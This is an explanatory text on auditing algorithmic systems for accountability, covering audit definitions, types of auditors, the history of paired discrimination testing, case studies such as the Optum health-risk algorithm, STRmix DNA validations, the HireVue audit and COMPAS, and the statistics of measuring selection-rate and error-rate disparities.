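# Auditing algorithmic systems before release and from outside as a route to accountability

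## What an algorithm audit is and the gap it is meant to close

An algorithm audit compares how an automated system behaves, or how its makers built it, with a stated expectation, so that others can hold someone to account for any difference. The expectation may come from a law, a company's published principles or a claim in its advertising. "System" here means software that makes or shapes decisions about people or content, together with the people and procedures around it. The auditee is the organisation whose system the auditor examines.

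Failures in such systems can be serious. *Radical Proposal* (2021), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, mentions a respected teacher who lost her job after an automated tool gave her a low rating, and a Black man whom police arrested after facial recognition software misidentified him. Deb Raji, the researcher whose ideas the article presents, says that outsiders such as journalists, academics, law firms and civil society groups often uncover these cases.

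Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) observed in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that outside audits tend to follow deployment, when the system has already harmed some of its users. People who work for the company could catch faults sooner. They can inspect the training data, talk to the engineers and advise managers to drop the product, but they answer to the organisation whose work they are judging. The paper, eight of whose nine authors worked at Google, proposed that companies audit themselves before launch, using a staged procedure called SMACTR.

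### What makes an assessment an audit

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with accountability as its stated or unstated aim. Auditors can count as independent even if they are the auditee's own employees, provided they work outside the team that engineered the system or run the audit as a separate process. The target must be specific, but auditors can test a public substitute when the product is closed. One audit of the exam-monitoring company Proctorio, for example, tested OpenCV, the open-source software its product is built on. The expectations can range from a general list of AI principles to a numerical threshold for hiring tools.

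The last condition, that an audit aim for accountability, excludes much research. Birhane and colleagues left out papers that study fairness or safety in the abstract and still found 341 academic audit studies in computing venues from 2018 to 2022.

Some writers use the word "audit" more narrowly, for tests that vary a system's inputs and record its outputs. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) takes this definition from the researcher Jakob Mökander, who considers such tests well suited to finding unlawful discrimination. The engineering body IEEE defines audits more broadly, to cover software processes as well as products, so an auditor may also examine how a company gathered its data or approved a release.

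Ordinary quality testing checks whether a product works reliably. Raji, Smart and colleagues point out that an AI product can pass its engineering tests and still break the ethical standards its maker has declared, just as a power plant can run without interruption while polluting its surroundings. Auditing uses some of the same techniques as quality testing, but it checks the product against those ethical standards.

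A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. Auditors often use benchmarks, but a score becomes audit evidence only when someone compares it with an expectation that a particular organisation has to meet. The choice of what to score also matters. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial face recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that this changed in 2019, after the outside audit Gender Shades, and that the institute's earlier tests had missed a large gap: the software's misidentification rate for Asian and African American people could be as much as 100 times the rate for white men.

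An algorithmic impact assessment is broader than an audit. The assessors, usually the organisation's own staff, ask open-ended questions about how the system may affect people and record the trade-offs behind its design. An audit focuses more on how the system behaves compared with a defined standard. The terms overlap in practice, and Stanford HAI describes companies' internal audits as impact assessments.

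### Accountability needs a forum

An audit can be technically sound and still leave the audited organization free to carry on as before. Whether it produces accountability depends on who receives the findings and what they can do about them. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article about European governance, Bovens (2007) treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain what it has done and why. The forum can question and judge that explanation, and the actor may face consequences if the judgment is unfavorable. A forum can be a court, a parliament, or a single journalist.

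Transparency does not meet this standard. A company that posts its test results online has informed the public but has not yet had to answer questions from anyone in particular. But Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and someone other than the forum may impose them. Public audit offices expose waste but usually cannot order anyone to stop it, so parliament has to put pressure on the minister. Outside auditors of algorithms have similarly limited power. A research group may show that a hiring tool disadvantages women, but a regulator, a court or a large customer has to force a change.

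Consequences can also be informal. Bovens gives the example of Edith Cresson, a European commissioner whose public image and career were ruined by bad publicity. Similarly, *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) treats "audit advocacy", in which auditors take their results to an audience that can press for change, as the sanction stage of an audit. This is somewhat generous, since publicity is a sanction only for a company that it can harm.

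Raji, Smart and colleagues define accountability more loosely than Bovens, as being responsible or answerable for a system and its effects. They add that the organisation must be answerable because an algorithm is not a moral or legal agent. Their definition does not specify a forum to which the organisation must answer. On Bovens's account, an internal audit produces accountability only if an executive, a board or some other recipient can question the product team and act on the answers.

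### Who counts as an auditor

Auditing standards classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. In a first-party, or internal, audit, an organisation examines its own work; corporate AI ethics teams often do this. In a second-party audit, the auditor is a customer or other contractual partner, or someone acting for it, such as a public agency testing for bias in a product it is buying. In a third-party audit, the auditor is outside the organisation and has no part in its contracts for the product. ISO (2025), the international standards organisation, still uses these labels in its draft auditing guidance.

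The third category contains people in very different positions. In 2018 Facebook engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. That made the non-profit a commissioned auditor, one that the auditee chooses and pays. An independent auditor, such as an academic, a journalist or a consumer group, does not work for the auditee or accept payment from it.

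Sources differ on which outside investigations count as audits. The ISO definition, as quoted by the EU's railway agency ERA, gives certification bodies and government agencies as its examples of third parties. Raji, Xu and colleagues credit journalists, academics and non-profits with exposing serious weaknesses in AI systems, but note that such work is not conventionally regarded as auditing. Birhane and colleagues do count it as auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which concerns developers of the most capable general-purpose models, reserves the term "frontier AI auditing" for third-party work with deep, secure access to non-public information.

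| Who does the work | Raji, Xu and colleagues | Birhane and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own audit team | First-party audit; internal oversight | Internal auditor, if separate from the builders | Self-assessment |
| A firm the company hires | Often labelled third-party, but arguably not external | Internal auditor | Third-party audit, given deep access and safeguards for independence |
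| An academic or journalist with public access only | External oversight, not conventionally an audit | External auditor | Third-party assessment, short of an audit |

The disagreement has practical effects. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires audits by "independent auditors", but Birhane and colleagues classify these audits as internal because the auditors work under contract to the company. A reader who sees the phrase "independent third-party audit" therefore still has to find out who chose the auditor, who paid, and what the auditor could see.

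### From housing tests to algorithms

The method of auditing algorithms from outside owes as much to the American civil rights movement as to accounting. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) recounts how civic groups and researchers in the 1940s and 1950s documented discrimination that federal statutes did not yet forbid. They needed evidence because they had to rely on persuasion, and some groups presented their findings to the businesses they had tested.

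Paired testing came out of these community audits. Two testers, matched on income and housing needs but differing in race, ask the same provider about the same type of home, and each separately records how they are treated. Turner and James (2015) explain in *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement* that the technique also served enforcement in the 1960s because trial courts prefer specific facts about specific encounters to general patterns.

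In 1977 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) used the technique in a national survey. HUD's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979) reports that about 300 white and 300 Black testers completed 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas and found widespread discrimination. Two testers can also be treated differently by chance, for example if another customer rents the flat between their visits. Researchers therefore came to favour a net measure, which subtracts the share of tests favouring the minority tester from the share favouring the white tester. Paired tests also cannot detect bias at the end of a transaction because, as HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014) points out, testers cannot legally put false information in a loan application.

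Hiring studies replaced the testers with paper. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, giving each a distinctively white or African American name. White names drew 50 percent more callbacks. Applicants with white names needed about 10 résumés for one callback and those with African American names about 15, according to NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*. (Vecchione and colleagues say that Black applicants were about 50 percent less likely to hear back; the 10-to-15 ratio implies about a third.)

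*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed similar audits of internet platforms. Its opening example was SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines developed with IBM. Employees noticed that users tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and adjusted the ranking to favour American's own flights. The airline's president told Congress that favouring its own flights was the competitive reason for building the system. In 1984 regulators gave anyone the right to request the ranking criteria.

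Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern platforms. Teams of engineers write the code, its behaviour depends on the data it processes, and nobody should expect to find a line that openly orders illegal discrimination. They set out five designs:

- In a code audit, researchers examine the algorithm itself, perhaps through an expert third party that keeps it confidential.
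- In a noninvasive user audit, people report or share what a platform showed them in normal use. This leaves the platform undisturbed, but without random assignment it is hard to establish causes.
- In a scraping audit, a script sends repeated requests to the platform and records the responses.
- In a sock puppet audit, programs pose as users with chosen characteristics, much as the fictitious résumés stood in for applicants.
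- In a crowdsourced audit, paid workers or volunteers take the place of those programs.

They thought the crowdsourced design was the most promising, partly because it carried less legal risk. They interpreted the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, to mean that scraping and automated fake accounts were risky, but that a real person using a website was unlikely to cause legal trouble.

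The proposal also changed the purpose of the method. A housing survey estimates how common discrimination is among many landlords, and no single landlord matters much. An algorithm audit usually investigates one company, because a few companies dominate online markets. Google's share of search, for example, reached 98 percent in some countries. Sandvig and colleagues concluded that such audits would be "inherently oppositional", closer to investigative reporting than to a survey, and that their targets would fight back. Vecchione and colleagues note that people now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit, including plain measurements of accuracy. They also warn that social scientists grew more distant from the communities that had started the testing as they pursued more tightly controlled experiments, and that auditors of algorithms could do the same.

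### What insiders and outsiders can each do

Internal auditors can see more of a system than outsiders can. Without the company's cooperation, an outsider can usually only send inputs and observe outputs, while training data and intermediate versions of the model remain trade secrets. Internal auditors can trace a bad result to a choice of data or design while that choice is still easy to reverse.

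Internal auditors also share an interest with the people they audit, as Raji, Smart and colleagues acknowledge. Raji, Xu and colleagues give two examples of where this can lead. Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing critiques of large language models, and Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Brundage and colleagues describe milder pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of a review or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

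Even a candid internal audit may be too narrow. A company that sells predictive software to police departments thinks more about what the police want than about the residents of the streets they patrol. Internal auditors also tend to focus on harms that are easy to measure. Critics have faulted Twitter, Facebook and the hiring software company HireVue for concentrating on fairness problems while neglecting privacy, misinformation or whether the product works at all.

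Outside auditors can start from the residents' question. Foxglove, a British legal non-profit, works with groups such as content moderators and warehouse workers, and Birhane and colleagues credit it with helping to reverse the exam regulator Ofqual's use of an algorithm to set A-level grades. This freedom comes with poor access and legal risk, and some companies have sued outside auditors or accused them of breaking anti-hacking laws. Not every academic is independent of the companies being studied. Many prominent papers in Birhane and colleagues' sample had co-authors from large technology companies, who were usually studying their own employers' systems.

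Outside audits have led to moratoriums, successful lawsuits and product redesigns. Raji, Xu and colleagues call their impact undeniable, but the examples they list are all successes. Birhane and colleagues surveyed the field more broadly and found such results fairly uncommon, though they caution that the effects of academic work are hard to detect and often take time to appear.

Companies can commission outside auditors to review a system before its release, as Google did when Business for Social Responsibility reviewed its celebrity face recognition system. But the company being audited selects the auditor and may control what the public learns. After the consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue, conflicting accounts of the findings circulated. Raji, Smart and colleagues hoped that internal audits would produce documents outsiders could check, but according to Birhane and colleagues, companies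 rarely publish their internal audits of specific products.

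## Choosing what to audit and what to compare it with

An auditor has to decide what to examine before deciding how to test it. For software that scores job applicants from recorded video interviews, the auditor could examine the model that turns answers into scores, or the whole product, including its instructions and captions. The auditor could also examine how an employer uses the scores to reject some people and interview others, or the organisation behind the tool and how it obtained its data.

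A tool can pass at one of these levels and fail at another. The model may score transcripts evenly across groups, but the product still fails a deaf applicant if it transcribes her speech incorrectly before scoring it. The facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed to be 100% accurate for all demographic groups, citing a test method from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Raji, Xu and colleagues object that this did not address how the company had sourced its face data, a practice that has led to legal action in California, Illinois and the European Union.

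An audit can also cover too much. Raji, Xu and colleagues point to audits of companies' environmental, social and governance records, which cover topics from global warming to executive pay and risk becoming a rubber stamp. A narrow audit can give a clear answer, as long as readers know what the auditor left out.

### What to compare it with

Laws carry more force than other standards because a court or regulator can act on a breach. Some legal tests are also easy to apply. Under the "four-fifths rule" in American hiring, a group suffers adverse impact if its selection rate is less than four fifths of the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 75 percent of men and 70 percent of women, the ratio is 0.93 and the tool meets the rule. But an auditor can apply the rule only with a record of each applicant's group. *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the consultancy ORCAA's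 report on its audit of HireVue, notes that employers often do not collect data on disability, religion or national origin.

An auditor can also hold a company to its own claims, a standard the company can hardly call unfair. EPIC's *In re HireVue* describes a complaint in which the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, told the Federal Trade Commission that HireVue falsely denied using facial recognition. But companies write these claims themselves and can promise very little.

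Professional norms are usually more detailed than laws, and the people who apply them know the work. HireVue (2020) published the summary of a separate audit of its assessments from the perspective of industrial-organisational psychology, the field that studies how employers select staff. But a profession may write its norms to fit what its members already do.

Comparing a system with the needs of the people it affects can reveal harms that no rule mentions. ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, and asked each how the tool could fail and what that would mean for them. These groups may want different things, and the company may have no duty to satisfy any of them. ORCAA cautioned that the concerns it listed did not mean HireVue had failed a widely agreed standard.

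### How auditors pick their targets

Raji, Xu and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance and health and found that public inspections tended to start from a complaint or an estimate of risk, because agencies lacked the capacity to inspect everyone. Complaints lead auditors to people who believe a system has harmed them, but people can complain only about what they notice. A patient, for example, may never learn that her hospital gave her a risk score.

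Some auditors choose systems by risk, based on how many people a system affects and how badly it could hurt them. Others choose a system because the public will care about the result. The Gender Shades audit of facial recognition named companies such as IBM and Microsoft to start a public conversation, as Raji explained in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021). According to the same article, people may find it harder to relate to bias in an algorithm that sets interest rates. Public attention alone is therefore a poor guide to what to audit.

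Legislators make the same choice when they require audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that badly designed schemes could neglect the harms that most affect people. It cites New York City's hiring-tool law as an example of a law whose scope is too narrow to change what employers do.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

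American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex health needs extra attention from nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who would benefit most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, audited one widely used product. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

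The researchers used a large academic hospital's 2013 to 2015 records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. They had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and what later happened to each patient. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished. The hospital automatically identified for the programme patients whose risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

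Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether Black and white patients with the same risk score had the same average outcome, or E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white], where E is the average, Y is the outcome and R is the risk score. The answer depended on which outcome they used.

| Patients with similar risk scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
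| Average cost, in the top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm treated Black and white patients about equally when judged by cost, but not when judged by health, because Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The software predicted medical spending, and American health care spends $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers attribute the gap to barriers such as transport and competing demands from work, and to worse relations between Black patients and doctors. The manufacturer had left race out of the inputs, but this did not prevent the disparity.

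To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically flagged for the programme from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The paper's abstract could be misread as giving the share of Black patients who receive help. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no hospital can know in advance. The team also trained new models, which showed a smaller gain that a real product could achieve. The Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1 percent when the model predicted cost and 26.7 percent when it predicted chronic conditions.

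The decision process barely corrected the model's error, even though doctors had the final say on many patients. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled. Picking patients at random from each band of scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, and picking those with the worst predicted health from each band would have made it 26.9 percent.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal risk scores, Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Together they tested an experimental version that predicted a mix of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The paper describes releasing an improved version only as a goal.

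In public, the developer, Optum, was more defensive. It thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, said the study had confirmed that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The company added that the product, Impact Pro, used more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* reports both statements. It also reports that New York's insurance and health regulators sent UnitedHealth a letter telling it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it.

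UnitedHealth was right that the model predicted cost well, but hospitals were using the scores to find patients who needed care, and the product failed at that.

### DNA software that met its standard

Crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret samples that may contain DNA from several people. The program compares a sample with a suspect's profile and produces a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if only other people did. Each laboratory must validate the software before using it in criminal cases. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) treated these validations as audits and compared them with ASB 018, a standard that a board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published in 2020.

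They found five validation reports in a public repository, more than 280 pages from four laboratories, all on the program STRmix. They listed everything the standard ASB 018 says a laboratory "shall" do and, where the wording was ambiguous, chose the most permissive interpretation. Under this reading, all five reports complied. They then worked out the standard's aims from its text and an official factsheet, and compared the reports with those aims.

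An analyst has to tell the program how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong estimate can change the result. The Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories tested accuracy using the true number, which an analyst in a real case does not know, so they tested the software but not the decision process that produces evidence for court. New York's laboratory used analysts' estimates in one of its two validations. The estimates were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and several of those samples produced false negatives, in which the software failed to link a true contributor to the sample.

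Maryland's laboratory reported false positive rates of up to 1.3 percent and false negative rates of up to 16 percent, and concluded that the software had performed as expected, without defining what rate would have counted as a failure. The accuracy tests in all five reports used only single-person samples, the easiest kind, although simple two-person mixtures are also suitable under the standard. None of the reports ruled out particular types of sample on the basis of the errors found.

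Jin and colleagues blame the wording of ASB 018, which calls for laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" wrong estimates but sets no minimum test. The standard also mentions "predetermined specifications" for performance but never requires a laboratory to write them down. One federal judge counted compliance with such standards in favour of admitting the software's results. Other judges have excluded results for samples outside the range a laboratory had validated. Defence lawyers will find it harder to argue for exclusion on that ground if the laboratory never set a clear range.

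The study shows only that these reports do not settle whether STRmix is reliable. Its authors estimate that about 100 American validation reports exist, so these five may not be typical, and an accreditation body might interpret the standard more strictly. Two of the authors frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of software. Only Maryland's report is presented as complying with the standard, ASB 018. Three of the five predate it, which supports the criticism, since laboratories could apparently meet the new standard without changing what they did.

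### The HireVue audit

"Audit washing" means using a weak or narrow audit to make a system look safer or fairer than the auditor showed it to be. Critics accused HireVue of something close to this in 2021.

In April and May 2020, ORCAA audited one use of HireVue's software, a set of ready-made assessments for recruiting students and other early-career candidates. The software scored recorded answers and games on eight traits, such as adaptability, and ranked the candidates. The highest-ranked went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer considered the rest. ORCAA wrote that this was not a comprehensive audit and that the use was not necessarily representative of HireVue's business. The audit did not cover the custom assessments that HireVue builds around a client's own measures, such as sales.

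ORCAA's first finding was that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". In its press release, HireVue (2021) quoted the sentence but replaced "the" with "[HireVue]", which made a finding about one product line seem to cover all of them. The release mentioned early-career hiring but called it "a representative use case". According to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, readers had to sign a legal agreement before they could open the eight-page report.

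HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that the company had been open to any type of audit and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use. She said the chosen assessments overlapped substantially with those most candidates take. ORCAA did not examine the training data or code, but Zuloaga said HireVue had not restricted its access. In *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021), she also announced plans for more audits.

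ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, said she could not comment. In its report, ORCAA said it had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging case because hard cases are more instructive. That is a good reason to choose a case, but it isn't evidence that the case is typical. ORCAA also praised HireVue for seeking an audit that no law required.

The audit did lead to at least one change. HireVue was setting aside about 5 percent of videos for human scoring, and the analysis showed that the rate differed by ethnicity, largely because minority candidates gave more very short answers. HireVue began scoring those answers by algorithm and reported that the gap had closed. ORCAA accepted the company's word on this and the other fixes. ORCAA also wrote the sentence that HireVue quoted, so it is partly responsible for how sweeping the claim sounded.

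The report was more cautious about accents and disability. HireVue was still studying how accents affected scores, and it considered disability only when it had the data. ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) alleged that the software company Intuit had denied a management position to an Indigenous Deaf woman who speaks with a deaf accent. She says the HireVue interview she took lacked subtitles for some spoken questions and could not transcribe her speech accurately, according to Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025). These allegations do not contradict ORCAA's findings about a different use five years earlier, but they concern a risk that the report had left open and the press release did not mention.

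### Questions to ask about an audit's scope

- Which product and version did the auditor test, and for what use?
- Did the tests include the people who operate the system and act on its results?
- What did the auditor leave out? Some reports make this easy to find: BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), on a hiring platform made by the company Harver, has a heading called "Out of Scope".
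- Who wrote the standard, and who chose it for this audit?
- Does the standard measure what matters to the people affected, or something easier to count?
- What result would have counted as a failure, and did the auditor decide that before testing?
- Did the auditor check that the company had fixed the problems, or take its word?
- Does the company's announcement claim more than the auditor's report?

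## Measuring a disparity and testing whether it is real

In most fairness audits, the auditor counts how often a system selects, rejects or flags people in each of two groups, then compares the rates. The hard parts are choosing which rate to compare and telling a real difference from one that arose by chance from who happened to apply.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the system selects. The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the group selected most often:

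selection rate = people selected ÷ people assessed

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

Suppose a hiring tool selects 120 of 400 women and 200 of 500 men. The selection rates are 30 and 40 percent, so the gap is 10 percentage points and the impact ratio is 0.75. Because that ratio is below 0.8, the tool fails the four-fifths rule in the federal hiring guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

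The ratio does not show the size of the gap. A tool that selects 3 percent of women and 4 percent of men also has an impact ratio of 0.75, although the gap is one percentage point. An auditor should therefore report the counts and rates as well as the ratio.

The measured disparity also depends on the employer's cut-off for selection. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-3.5 rate 801 applicants for teaching jobs in Texas on a scale from 1 to 5. If selection required a 5, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants. If a 4 was enough, white applicants did better, and with a cut-off of 3 the groups were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, but an auditor who chooses the cut-off after seeing such results can influence whether the audit finds a disparity and which group it favors.

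The rule may not last. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. If that happens, auditors could still calculate the ratio, and New York City's hiring-tool law separately requires it.

### How much of the gap could be chance

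Next year's applicants would produce slightly different selection rates even if nobody changed the tool. A 95 percent confidence interval allows for this. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true gap in about 95 of every 100 samples. For selection rates p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, a common approximation is:

gap ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

In the example, this gives 10 points plus or minus about 6. With a tenth as many people (12 of 40 women and 20 of 50 men), the interval is about three times as wide.

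| | 400 women, 500 men | 40 women, 50 men |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.62 to 0.90 | 0.42 to 1.34 |
| Gap in selection rates | 10 points | 10 points |
| 95% interval for the gap | 4 to 16 points | −10 to 30 points |

With 900 applicants, the auditor can say that the tool selected women less often and that chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the interval for the ratio reaches 0.90, so the auditor cannot be as confident that the tool's underlying ratio is below 0.8.

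With 90 applicants, the auditor can report that women did worse in this sample, but the data are consistent with both a tool that slightly favours women and one that puts them 30 points behind. A company that announced "no significant difference" on this evidence would mislead its readers. Under the federal guidelines, a large difference may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers, and a smaller one may count if it is significant both statistically and in practice.

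To choose a sample size, the auditor first decides on the smallest gap that would matter. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap, using the usual 5 percent threshold for false alarms, each group needs about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a difference between rates of 30 and 40 percent takes about 350 people per group. Detecting one between 35 and 40 percent takes about 1,470, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample needed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found in simulations of fairness audits that data can matter more than access to the model's internals. The need for large samples is one reason why.

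### Counting the mistakes

Selection rates do not show whether the system picked the right people. If the auditor knows what happened to them afterwards, it is possible to count the system's mistakes. For a tool that flags defendants as likely to reoffend, the main measures are:

- **Base rate (p):** people who reoffended ÷ everyone assessed.
- **False positive rate (FPR):** people flagged who did not reoffend ÷ everyone who did not reoffend.
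- **False negative rate (FNR):** people not flagged who reoffended ÷ everyone who reoffended.
- **Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV):** people flagged who reoffended ÷ everyone flagged.

The false positive rate and precision both concern people wrongly flagged. The false positive rate is the chance that a defendant who will stay out of trouble is flagged anyway, which matters to that defendant. A judge looking at a flagged defendant is more concerned with precision, which is how often such flags are right.

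### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial product that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, denied this, and the two sides were using different measures of bias.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. Of the 400 cases checked, 3.75 percent were wrong matches.

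ProPublica's reporters counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending because Northpointe's guide said the COMPAS score was meant to predict a new offence in that period. They treated scores of 5 and above as "higher risk" because the guide said supervising agencies took more interest in medium and high scores. They calculated the error rates from data on 7,214 people, most of them Black or white.

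| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely to be labelled low risk. In a separate analysis that adjusted for age, gender, earlier crimes and later reoffending, ProPublica found that Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a higher score.

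Northpointe replied that the fair test was whether a high score meant the same thing for both races. ProPublica's own table shows that COMPAS did well on that test. Flagged Black defendants reoffended 63 percent of the time and flagged white defendants 59 percent, a difference with a 95 percent interval of about 0 to 8 points. The interval for the difference in false positive rates is about 18 to 25 points. Other critics of ProPublica showed that COMPAS was also calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

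Some critics also thought 5 was too low a score to call higher risk. But when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely rated high risk. Northpointe objected that one of ProPublica's analyses made the score look less accurate. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica accepted that this analysis gave a lower figure and said it included people followed for less than two years because the technique could take time into account.

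Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected by an identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

It follows from counting people, as in an example with 1,000 defendants, a base rate of 0.5, and a tool with a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4.

1. 500 defendants reoffend, and the tool flags 60 percent of them, or 300.
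2. Those 300 are 60 percent of everyone flagged, so the tool flags 500 people in all and 200 of them wrongly.
3. The other 500 defendants did not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 200 ÷ 500, or 0.40.

If another group of 1,000 defendants has a base rate of 0.3, and precision and the false negative rate stay the same, the tool correctly flags 180 of the 300 who reoffend and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 who do not. The false positive rate is 0.17, less than half the first group's, although a flagged defendant is equally likely to reoffend in both groups.

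When base rates differ between two groups, an imperfect tool that flags people cannot have the same precision, false positive rate and false negative rate in both, so a developer must choose which difference to accept. If the tool lowered the first group's false positive rate to 0.17 at the same precision, it would miss about 74 percent of that group's reoffenders. If the developer instead set both groups' false positive rates at 0.3 and false negative rates at 0.4, precision would be 0.67 in the first group and 0.46 in the second.

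Which error rate to compare depends on what happens to the people flagged. Chouldechova considered a simple policy that gives flagged defendants the longest allowed penalty and everyone else the shortest. Among people who do not reoffend, the gap between the groups' average penalties is then the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. At the rates ProPublica found, if a flag added 12 months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than similar white defendants. If a flag instead led to help, as in the hospital programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the people the tool missed would have the most to lose.

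The identity explains why the error rates differed, but it does not show that COMPAS was fair. It takes the base rates as given, and ProPublica measured those rates using arrests. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing, and the precision figures are distorted too. Barenstein (2019) also reported in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its two-year samples. This inflates the base rates and precision but has much less effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

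### Changing one attribute at a time

A gap in selection rates may come from the tool or from real differences between the applicants. The paired test used in the housing and hiring studies separates the two by changing only one attribute. It suits software because an auditor can submit the same application thousands of times under different names.

Gaebler and colleagues followed up their impact ratios by making eight versions of each real application, one for every combination of four races and two genders. They changed names, pronouns and titles, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities. They also asked the language models to guess each applicant's race and gender, and the guesses usually matched the intended identity more than 90 percent of the time. Across eight models, women scored moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants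 generally scored moderately higher than white applicants. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions or replaced the school district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

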